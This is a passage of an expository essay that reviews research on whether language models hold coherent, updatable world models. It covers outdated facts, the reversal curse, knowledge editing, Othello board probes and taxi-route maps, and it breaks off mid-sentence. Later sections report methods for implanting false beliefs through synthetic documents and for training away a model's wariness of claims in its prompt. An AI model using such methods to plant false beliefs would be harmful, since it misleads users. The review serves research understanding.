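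When the models wrote freely in response to undated questions from the conflict cases, none wrote the older name more than 10% of the time or the newer one more than 21%. Some answers named no one, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." With a date prefix, Llama gave the newer name the higher probability in 81% of conflict cases but wrote it in only 1% of those tested. The researchers chose base models because training in conversation could obscure what the weights contain. That makes sense for a study of what models store, but it means that the conflict rate cannot predict how often a chatbot's users would see an old name.

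Base models also give inconsistent answers about the present year. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked a small one for the current year in ten different ways, its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After conversational training, the same model answered 2023 all ten times. In the main part of its training text, 2008 was the most common year in phrases such as "In [year]", although the text ran to 2023.

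For such a model, the undated question may have no single right answer, because a page containing the question "Who is the head of state of France?" could have been written in 2008, 2013 or 2020. Giving Sarkozy some probability is then a sensible estimate of how the page continues. The same estimate is not justified for a chatbot with today's date in its prompt, because the date establishes which year the question is about.

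Still, the experiments show that models sometimes prefer an outdated answer because they fail to recall a newer fact they have stored. No record of a deployed chatbot could show this. The finding helps both sides of the dispute with Marcus. The critics' argument depends on the correct fact having been available to the system, and in these cases it was, at least in the weights. Defenders can point out that the same model ranks the right name above the outdated one once the question includes a date, so it had stored more than its undated answer showed.

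### Models that cannot know the answer

A date cue can bring out only what a model has stored. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models for financial research, each on text from before a fixed date, with cutoffs ranging from 1999 to 2024. They wanted to test forecasts fairly, since a model that has read about a market crash cannot really predict it.

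To check that the training data contained nothing from after each model's cutoff, the researchers gave each model a list of three consecutive presidents, with the year each took office, followed by a later year and a blank. No model correctly named a president elected after its cutoff. The 1999 model answered Bill Clinton instead of George W. Bush. Several models from the early 2010s answered "Bill Gates" for the president who took office in 2021. These models lacked the newer fact, so including the year in the prompt could not help them produce it.

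The same table shows that identical wrong answers can have different causes. Asked who took office in 2009, the model with text up to 2005 answered "George W.", as did the model with text up to 2019. The first could not have learned of Barack Obama's election. The second had text covering all eight years of his presidency, so it failed either to store the fact or to recall it. Models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 had answered correctly. A wrong answer to a question that includes a date therefore does not show that the fact is missing, although a correct answer is good evidence that it is stored.

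### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

If a model can fail to give a stored fact even when the question specifies a date, researchers need a way to look for the fact that does not depend on the model's answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what three models could express with what their internal activity contained. The models had seven to nine billion weights each, and were tested on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

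The researchers measure knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each wrong one, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, such as the probability of the answer, or internal. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier on other questions to tell from the model's activity whether an answer was correct. A model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a higher K than any external one.

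One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Google's model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. It ranked the correct answer higher in only three of the eight pairs, so its K was 3/8. The classifier ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its K was 1.

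Across the three models, internal K was on average 40% higher than the best external K, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of all questions, the model never gave the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one. Failure to produce a fact, even over a thousand attempts, is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

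But the researchers had to supply the true answer before the classifier could recognise it, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Information that only an outside classifier can use also doesn't improve the model's own replies. On accounts that base understanding on what a system can do with a fact, such as Elga and Rayo's access tables, hidden knowledge would count as little understanding. It weakens the claim that the fact is absent, but it is no reason to say that the model understands the fact.

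These models are small by current standards. The study by Calderon and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the strongest models hold facts they fail to recall, although it excluded facts that change. It found that famous and obscure facts differ mainly in how well models recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages in the sample and 94.5% from the least visited. Without step-by-step reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. By this evidence, a strong model that names the wrong mayor of a small town may well have the right name in its weights.

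Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning helps models find what they have stored, because better guessing alone should have helped about equally with both kinds of fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts with reasoning switched on.

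In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested newer models on facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23% of open questions correctly without search and more than 90% with it, so most of its errors without search came from missing knowledge.

They also looked inside three open models when the prompt contained both an old and a new fact. In one prompt, a list of facts placed the footballer Anthony Gordon at Newcastle United, while his Wikipedia page placed him at Barcelona. When Qwen3-8B got such questions wrong, the new club typically ranked above the old one partway through the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. This resembles the competition that Hossain and colleagues found in the upper layers of their models, except that here the new fact came from the Wikipedia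 page in the prompt. The researchers observed the rankings without changing them, so they cannot say what caused the reversal.

The two larger models rarely passed over a page in the prompt. In a separate test, Walters and colleagues asked models whether outdated statements about athletes' clubs were accurate, with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, accepted none of 50 statements, and an OpenAI model with 20 billion accepted one. Qwen3-8B accepted eight of 49. When the models had to find the same page among search results, Gemma accepted 14 and the OpenAI model 11, so nearly all of these two models' errors came from failing to get to the page.

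### Right once and right every time

Critics complain about unstable answers as well as wrong ones, but most tests ask each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often strong models are consistently right. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

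The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every question family. When Kelly and colleagues required every answer to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

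Some of the gap is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four right answers in a row only 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time. The test also uses only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, which makes failures more common than on easy questions in general. And 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, so the exam provides little direct evidence about questions such as who is president. But it shows that the best models of late 2026 can have an ability and sometimes fail to use it. A single failure on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing.

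Rewording a question without changing its meaning seems to have little effect on average, and may matter less than repeated tries suggest. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions. Adding a date cue is different because it changes the question's meaning. Reversing the question did matter, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Most models, though, could pick the right answer from a list as easily for a reverse question as for a direct one.

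A chatbot would also answer inconsistently if an old and a new name were nearly tied. Suppose it gives the former president's name with probability 0.6 and the current one's with probability 0.4. In four separate conversations, it would name the current president at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, and all four times with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Someone who saw only one answer might conclude that the chatbot knew or didn't know who the president was, depending on which name it gave, even though the probabilities stayed the same. This could explain some of the day-to-day changes that Full Fact recorded, although search could explain them too.

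If the chatbot always chose the more probable name instead, it would name the former president every time. Repeating the question would therefore not show whether it had also learned the current president's name, but adding the date might.

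## Training experiments: whether a new fact reaches what follows from it

A date cue corrects some outdated answers, and defenders can attribute those errors to poor recall. Critics have a stronger case when a model states the new fact correctly but reasons as though nothing had changed. In July 2024 Keir Starmer succeeded Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. Sunak's wife is Akshata Murty, and Starmer's is Victoria Starmer. Anyone who knows about both marriages and hears of the change can work out that the prime minister's wife is now Victoria Starmer. A model that names Starmer as prime minister but Murty as the prime minister's wife makes the same mistake as the inconsistent chatbot.

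Experiments on this kind of error also address the weak point in Marcus's argument, which is his claim that the correct fact was available to the model. Researchers can add the new fact themselves, confirm with a direct question that the model has it, and check that the model knows whom Starmer married before asking who the prime minister's wife is. If the model then answers wrongly, a knowledge gap cannot be the reason. The model might still have failed to recall the fact, since the direct question may bring out Starmer's name when the indirect one does not. But being able to recite a fact without being able to use it is much of what critics mean by a lack of understanding.

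### The reversal curse

The best-known early result concerns a simpler inference. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" fail to answer questions about "B is A". They fine-tuned models (gave already trained models further training) on facts about fictional celebrities. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that no model could have seen the pairs before. In one example, Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". When a prompt gave only the description, the correct name was no more probable than random words, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). The failure also occurs with facts about real people. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns that Tom Cruise's mother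 is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but cannot name Pfeiffer's son.

A model with this fault could learn "Victoria Starmer is married to Keir Starmer" and still be unable to complete "Keir Starmer is married to". It would then fail to name the prime minister's wife, however well it had learned who the prime minister was.

The cause seems to be next-token prediction, because a sentence that begins with Victoria teaches the model to produce "Keir" after "Victoria" but not "Victoria" after "Keir". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model. After training in the forward direction only, the model gives the correct answer to the reverse question exactly the same score as every wrong answer. This fits what Berglund and colleagues observed.

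*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence has a valid reverse. "Keir Starmer is a barrister" does not imply that any given barrister is Keir Starmer. A fair test has to reverse the relation, not just the word order. Marriage is suitable because if one person is married to another, the second is also married to the first.

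Later work has shown that the curse is not a fixed limit of neural networks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, got about 80% on one reversal task where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on reversals by training them on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with the names kept intact. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap is modest in a recent large model such as GPT-5.

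But a model can answer in both directions without having a single record of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internal activity of models that no longer showed the reversal curse after training. They found little sign of a single representation that served both directions, and the activity looked more like two separate entries, one for each. Such a model would answer correctly whichever of the Starmers the question named, but only because it had learned their marriage separately in each direction.

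### What an edit leaves behind

Knowledge editing is an attempt to change one fact in a model without retraining it. The most direct methods locate the weights that link a phrase such as "the prime minister of the United Kingdom" to a name, and overwrite them. Researchers at first judged an edit mainly by whether the model gave the new name. In 2023, two test sets added questions about what follows from the edit. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, contains multi-step questions whose answers depend on an edited fact, and RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, tests other facts that should change along with it. On these tests, edited models often repeated the new fact when asked for it but failed to apply it.

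Newer editing methods still do not reliably carry a new fact through to what follows from it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) opens with the prime minister's wife as an example of the problem. It tests AlphaEdit, a method published in 2025, on the language model Qwen3-32B. When the model answered without reasoning first, it gave the new fact in response to 96.5% of direct questions and 63.2% of reworded ones. It correctly answered 4.3% of multi-step questions that depended on the new fact.

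Such a result depends on the editing tool as much as on the model. Qwen3 learned about each old office-holder from many documents, some of which presumably mentioned the prime minister's wife by name. If the model stored "the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty" as a separate association, an edit to the prime minister's name will not change it. A critic can fairly answer that storing these facts separately is the very lack of understanding at issue, since a system with one record of who holds the office would have no second association for the edit to miss.

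### When the new facts are in the prompt

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares facts that models read in the prompt with facts they learned by fine-tuning. Its 500 questions use chains of Wikidata facts that were correct in September 2025. One extends the wife question by asking for the birthplace of the prime minister's spouse. To answer it, a model has to connect the office to Starmer, Starmer to his wife Victoria, and Victoria to her birthplace.

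The researchers first asked each model about every fact in the chain separately, ten times, and counted a fact as known if the model's most common answer was correct. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, has a training cutoff of June 2024, so it could not have learned of Starmer's appointment in training. They then asked the full question with and without the missing facts supplied. A model passed only if its final answer was right and its reasoning agreed with every fact in the chain. They checked the reasoning because a model that still took Sunak to be prime minister would be right by luck if his wife and Starmer's came from the same town.

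| Model | Passed with no facts supplied | Passed with missing facts in the prompt | Passed after fine-tuning on missing facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion weights | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 4.5% | 83.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | not tested |

The paper's abstract stresses that supplying correct facts can make performance worse, but this happened mostly in separate tests of programming and mathematics and with the Llama models. On questions like the one about the prime minister's spouse, the Qwen and GPT models did far better when the facts were in the prompt, while fine-tuning hardly helped the Qwen models. The fine-tuning results alone do not prove that a model learned the facts but failed to work out what follows from them, because a model that never learned the facts would score just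 as badly.

Putting the new facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will reach the right conclusion either. When Feng and colleagues supplied the missing facts for all 500 questions together, the smallest Qwen model fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. In the programming tests, models had to write code using facts about current software libraries. The reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with all the facts in 77.0% of tasks, but only 40.6% of its attempts also produced working code, so a model can use the facts it is given correctly and still reach the wrong result.

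### The mayor of New York, asked for in two ways

Gao and colleagues checked whether their models had learned each fact, so their results bear more directly on the critics' complaint. Their main test set contains 38 changes, most of them new heads of government, heads of state or company chiefs. The new leaders are fictional, such as a British prime minister named Eleanor Sterling, so no model can have stored anything about them. The researchers kept only cases in which the unedited model knew all the unchanged facts and could answer the full multi-step question with the old office-holder's name. After training, they asked 1,080 multi-step questions that each depended on one new fact and 32 harder ones that each depended on two or three.

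In one of the changed facts, Cassandra Vane was mayor of New York. When asked directly who headed the city's government, a trained model named Vane. When asked who headed the government of the place where the publisher Grove Press is based, it identified the place as New York City but then named Eric Adams. This was typical of models trained the same way, which answered 75.4% of direct questions correctly and 1.2% of multi-step ones.

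The model's reasoning on the direct question suggests why. It called the information about Vane possibly "hypothetical or fictional" and decided to use it because the user had provided it, although the prompt contained no such information. It had picked up this attitude from its teacher. Gao and colleagues train by distillation, in which one copy of a model, the teacher, answers questions with the new fact in its prompt, and another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers without it. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

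D_KL( p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q) )

Here q is a question, r is a response, c is the text containing the new fact, and θ and θ′ are the weights of the teacher and the student. The quantity is zero when the student, without the text, gives every response the same probability as the teacher does with the text. A student that matches its teacher well will also reproduce any doubt about the fact in the teacher's responses. In this experiment the text was a short biography of Vane and a bare statement that she headed the city government. Teachers with such statements in the prompt often produced reasoning that the fact was probably fictional but that they had to answer as if it were true. Students learned to answer that way when asked about the fact directly, and otherwise kept their old answer.

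To fix this, Gao and colleagues replaced the bare statement with a background story. For Sterling, this was an invented BBC report, dated May 2027, in which she wins an election, accepts the King's invitation to form a government and moves into Downing Street. Instead of rewordings of "Who is the prime minister?", they trained the student on questions that required combining the new fact with an old one, such as who leads the country where the Magna Carta was signed. The scores below are for Qwen3-32B when it reasons step by step before answering.

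| How the model got the new facts | Direct questions | Multi-step, one new fact | Multi-step, two or three new facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the prompt, without training | 100% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Overwritten weights (AlphaEdit) | 17.5% | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| Isolated facts, direct training questions, teacher's reasoning copied | 75.4% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Stories, direct training questions, teacher's reasoning copied | 100% | 44.4% | 45.8% |
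| Isolated facts, multi-step training questions, answers only | 85.1% | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| Stories, multi-step training questions, answers only | 98.2% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

Some scores in the last column are higher than those beside them, probably because a few of the 32 hard questions ask for a yes or no.

Stories helped most when the model reasoned before it answered. When it answered without reasoning first, after multi-step training, isolated facts did slightly better than stories on questions with one new fact (95.2% against 93.8%) and worse only on questions with several (59.4% against 71.9%). So stories do more than help the model store the fact, and their main effect may be to make it less likely to reject the fact while reasoning.

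Training on multi-step questions had a separate effect. One hard question was who leads the government of the country whose head of state is Sebastian I, the invented British king. A model trained on the stories but only on direct questions placed Sebastian in Spain and named Sofia Carrasco, the invented president of Chile. A model trained on multi-step questions correctly named Eleanor Sterling.

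These experiments are unfair to the model in one respect, because Vane is fictional and a model that suspects this is right. The problem is worse with a set of deliberately false edits, such as one that makes Swedish the official language of Japan. After multi-step training, Qwen3 gave the edited answer to 89.0% of such questions when it answered at once. When it reasoned first, the figure fell to 43.6%, often because it remembered the truth while reasoning. This drop shouldn't count as a failure to understand Japan. News of a real prime minister would agree with thousands of other documents, so a model would have much less reason to reject it.

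### Why the prompt has the advantage

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of the two routes, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash received the same documents either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The model answered almost all reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities correctly when the whole data set was in its prompt, and almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose a name it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description.

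They also built a miniature world of 110 categories with nonsense names, so that nothing the model already knew could help. If "gruds" are a type of "abmes" and abmes are "rony", a model should conclude that gruds are rony. Like the inference about the prime minister's wife, this conclusion follows from two sentences that may never have appeared together. The model again did better with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals here, probably because the model could also reach the answer through related facts. The model did poorly with either method when training gave only a category's parent and the test asked for everything that followed.

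Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on how accessible information is. "The prime minister is Starmer" and "Starmer is married to Victoria" together imply who the prime minister's wife is, but the answer still has to be inferred. With both sentences in the prompt, the model can combine them when it receives the question. Fine-tuning on each sentence makes that sentence more probable but does nothing to combine the two.

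If this is right, a model could combine the facts before training, and they tested this fix. They put the documents in a model's prompt, asked it to write down what followed from them, and added its conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose to about the level the model reached with the documents in its prompt, and in many cases above it. For the prime minister, the extra data would include the sentence "The prime minister's wife is Victoria Starmer". The model could not have written such conclusions reliably without being able to make the inference, even though a critic could call adding them to the data filling in a table one row at a time.

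Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and fine-tuning does better than prompting on some tasks. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned invented languages defined by grammatical rules. Most models handled new strings from the same language better after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning seems good at teaching a pattern from many instances, but a change of prime minister is a single fact with many consequences.

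### How firmly a model holds what it has learned

A model might use a new fact and still drop it when someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure what they call belief depth by testing whether a model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for true ones. They define belief depth by behaviour and internal structure, so using the measure does not require deciding whether models have beliefs in the full sense.

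The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. To see whether the fact had spread, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Overwriting weights with AlphaEdit worked badly here too. A persuasive prompt worked well, but the model often gave up the fact when another model argued against it over several turns or when the researchers told it to rely on common sense.

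Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents worked best. These were texts such as news articles and textbook passages, all written as if the fact were true. The model then applied most of the facts in distant tasks and defended them in debate. Many paraphrases of one text worked less well than varied documents, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result for stories. Training on varied documents also resembles how a model learns about a real prime minister in its original training.

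How fully a model absorbed a new fact depended on how plausible the fact was. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every invented event dated after the model's cutoff and three of the five dated before it. A change of prime minister is similar to the events they missed. In a much less plausible case, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Lewis's account of divided belief fits that model well.

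A fact stated in the prompt is almost the opposite, easy for a model to use and easy to dislodge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an unmodified Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it acted on such facts without mentioning the prompt only 9% of the time. Further training on documents about ten thousand other false facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, raised this to 86% for facts it had not been trained on. The model's internal activity also stopped marking those facts as false. Training can therefore remove a model's caution about the prompt, but that caution is not obviously a defect, since a user who writes that Starmer has resigned may be wrong.

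### Two readings of poor propagation

Critics take these failures to show that the model has no integrated picture of the world. If the model used one representation of the prime minister to answer every question about the office, changing it would also change the answers about the prime minister's wife, party and birthplace. AlphaEdit changed the name and almost nothing else, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found separate entries for the two directions of a single fact. Critics can also question the model's correct answers from before the edit. A model that correctly named Murty as the prime minister's wife in 2023 may have been repeating a sentence from its training text without making the inference, and only the edit revealed this.

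Defenders blame the way engineers update weights. After one kind of training, a Qwen3 model answered 1.2% of multi-step questions correctly, but it answered 97.5% when the facts were in its prompt. It could therefore make the inferences, and the training had failed to make the new fact usable in them. A better training method raised the 1.2% to 94.4%, took about 0.6 hours of processor time per fact, and did little damage to the model's existing knowledge. That improvement would be hard to explain if the model had no way of connecting an office to other facts.

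The defenders' reading better fits the comparison between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights, but it is more limited than it may seem. Defenders credit the model with reasoning well over a text, which the Llama models in Feng and colleagues' tests did not do, and they concede that the weights do not keep their contents consistent. Models that learn isolated facts fall far short of the updatable world model Marcus demands, though learning from stories and practising using them brings models much closer.

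A further experiment could distinguish the readings more clearly. Researchers could teach a model fifty real changes of office from after its cutoff, choosing successors whose spouses it can already name. The training questions would cover each successor's party, home town and earlier career, but never mention a spouse. The researchers would then ask for the spouse of each current office-holder. If the model named the old office-holders' spouses while answering the practised kinds of question correctly, it would have learned a list of consequences, as the critics suspect. If it named the new spouses, the training would have changed something that other answers depend on. As a control, the researchers could ask the same questions with the fifty changes in the prompt, to see whether the model can make the inference at all. Failure there too would favour the critics much more strongly, because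 flawed training could not explain it.

Gao and colleagues' results point towards the defenders' prediction but don't settle the matter. Their model could answer forms of question absent from its training, such as true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank. But in the test questions they print with a single new fact, the office-holder's name is usually the final answer. To answer the question about the prime minister's wife, the model has to produce the name as an intermediate step and then reason from it.

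## Whether a system that errs on facts can still model part of the world

One of Gao and colleagues' models named a different mayor of New York depending on how the question described the city. A model that connects facts this poorly might still represent some other part of the world well. Researchers have looked for such representations directly, mostly in small domains like board games, where they can check every answer.

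Marcus wants stable, updatable representations of particular things and their properties, but researchers usually look for something less demanding. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), they have converged on a working definition in which a world model is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. If the data are lists of moves in a game, the hidden state is the position on the board. In a note on a rival definition, Marcus concedes that perhaps any sort of model would qualify if "state" is read broadly enough.

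### Reading a game board from a model's activity

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the squares played doesn't directly show who holds which square, because a disc may have changed colour several times.

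In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The lists contained no picture of the board and no rules. After training, the model's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that began with one particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

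To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while a probe on a network with random weights got about 26% wrong. The random network is an important control because a probe is itself trained, so it can work out part of the board from any information about the moves that reaches it.

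Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, did much worse, with error rates that never fell below 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure to the labels. A linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time when they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, but never more than 75% of the time when they labelled it as black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, since the researchers may have looked for it in a form that the model doesn't use.

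A successful probe has a different weakness, because the structure it finds may play no part in producing the system's output. Beckmann and Queloz imagine hearing legal moves called out during a game of Othello, then finding a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of the board. Whoever calls the moves seems to be consulting the seeds, but the grid could be a by-product that doesn't affect the calls. One way to find out is to move a seed and check whether the calls change.

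### Changing the board inside the model

Researchers do the same to a network when they intervene on its internal activity. They keep the list of moves the same, change the activity so that the probe decodes a different board, and check whether the model now predicts moves that are legal on that board. Nanda and colleagues changed the activity by adding a direction to it, as in Hossain and colleagues' single-direction edit. They used the direction that the probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty".

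The researchers tested this intervention on 1,000 positions, counting an error for each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it left out. Judged against the changed board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. When the researchers erased a disc instead of changing its colour, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

These results are much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the predictions followed the altered board rather than the moves in the prompt. Li and colleagues' earlier interventions worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model cannot have been recalling a game with that position.

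However, the model doesn't always depend on the full board. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the full board. Near the end, most of the few empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut can be enough. Yet changing the represented board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The model seems to have both a board and some quicker methods, similar to the mix of mechanisms Beckmann and Queloz describe in larger models.

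*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the model's procedure as two steps, in which it updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that in chess, linear probes recover which piece stands on which square, and that editing those features shifts the probabilities of moves in predictable ways. *MetaOthello* makes the problem harder by varying the rules, so that the same list of moves leads to different boards. A model then has to represent which rules apply as well as what has happened, somewhat as a chatbot needs the date as well as the order of presidents to say who holds office.

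In 2025 Marcus called the Othello work "the only solid result" of its kind he had seen, though he described the world model itself as "alleged". He knew of no systematic success in more complicated games, let alone in open-ended settings. The chess results weaken his objection about more complicated games, but not the one about open-ended settings, because a model trained on one game doesn't have to deal with politics, changing office-holders or conflicting documents.

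### Places, dates and what a probe leaves open

General language models also contain information about place and time. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 and could read from it the approximate location of a named place and the approximate date of a historical figure's death. Llama 2 is a closer comparison than a board-game model to a system that names the wrong president, since nobody had trained it specifically to produce maps or timelines.

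But a date that can be read from a model's activity may not affect its answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues' small model, for example, could state the year given in its prompt while using verb tenses that fit a different year. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason for caution. Several descriptions of the same situation may be readable from a model's activity, and a probe cannot show which of them the model uses. In the Othello model, one probe accurately read the discs as black and white and another accurately read them as mine and yours, so accuracy alone could not show which description affected the model's moves.

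A probe might likewise identify Trump as the current president from the internal activity of a chatbot that answers "Biden". Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, and finding it would make it unlikely that the chatbot answered wrongly because it lacked the fact. It would not show that the chatbot could use the fact to work out who signs bills.

### Good directions from an impossible map

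Another approach is to test whether a model's answers fit a single coherent structure, without examining its internal activity. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" and "north". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

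The models did well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But a test of single turns can be easy to pass. In an example the researchers give, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without representing anything about the board.

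They therefore devised a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes for both, because the streets ahead are the same. The compression score measures how well the model does this, with 1 for a perfect map. The researchers also forced some journeys off course by replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

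| Journeys used in training | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

A probe could read the taxi's position almost perfectly from the models, even though they treated the same position differently depending on how the taxi had got there. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's journeys, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few slips could have produced this, they added errors at the same rate to journeys from the true map, and the map reconstructed from those journeys was much closer to Manhattan.

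Gao and colleagues' model failed in a similar way. It gave one mayor for "New York" and another for "the place where Grove Press is based", though both phrases refer to the same city. This inconsistency is better evidence of an incoherent model of the world than an outdated answer is, because an outdated answer could come from a coherent model with one outdated fact.

The random-walk model complicates the critics' argument, though. It failed the compression test half the time, yet its routes were valid 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random. Part of a world model can be flexible and useful without fitting into a consistent whole. The compression score depends on a cut-off, since the researchers counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%, although they also tried other rules.

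Training data also matters. In the same study, two Othello models looked similar on the older tests, but on the stricter tests the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. The championship model also failed as soon as the researchers introduced unexpected moves. General language models showed a comparable gap between tests in a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different clues as equivalent when they left the same seatings possible.

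### Orbits without Newton's law

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the principle behind its predictions. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's theory explained that shape and also applied to problems Kepler's rules did not cover. The researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

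They then gave the model some further training on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law for this force is

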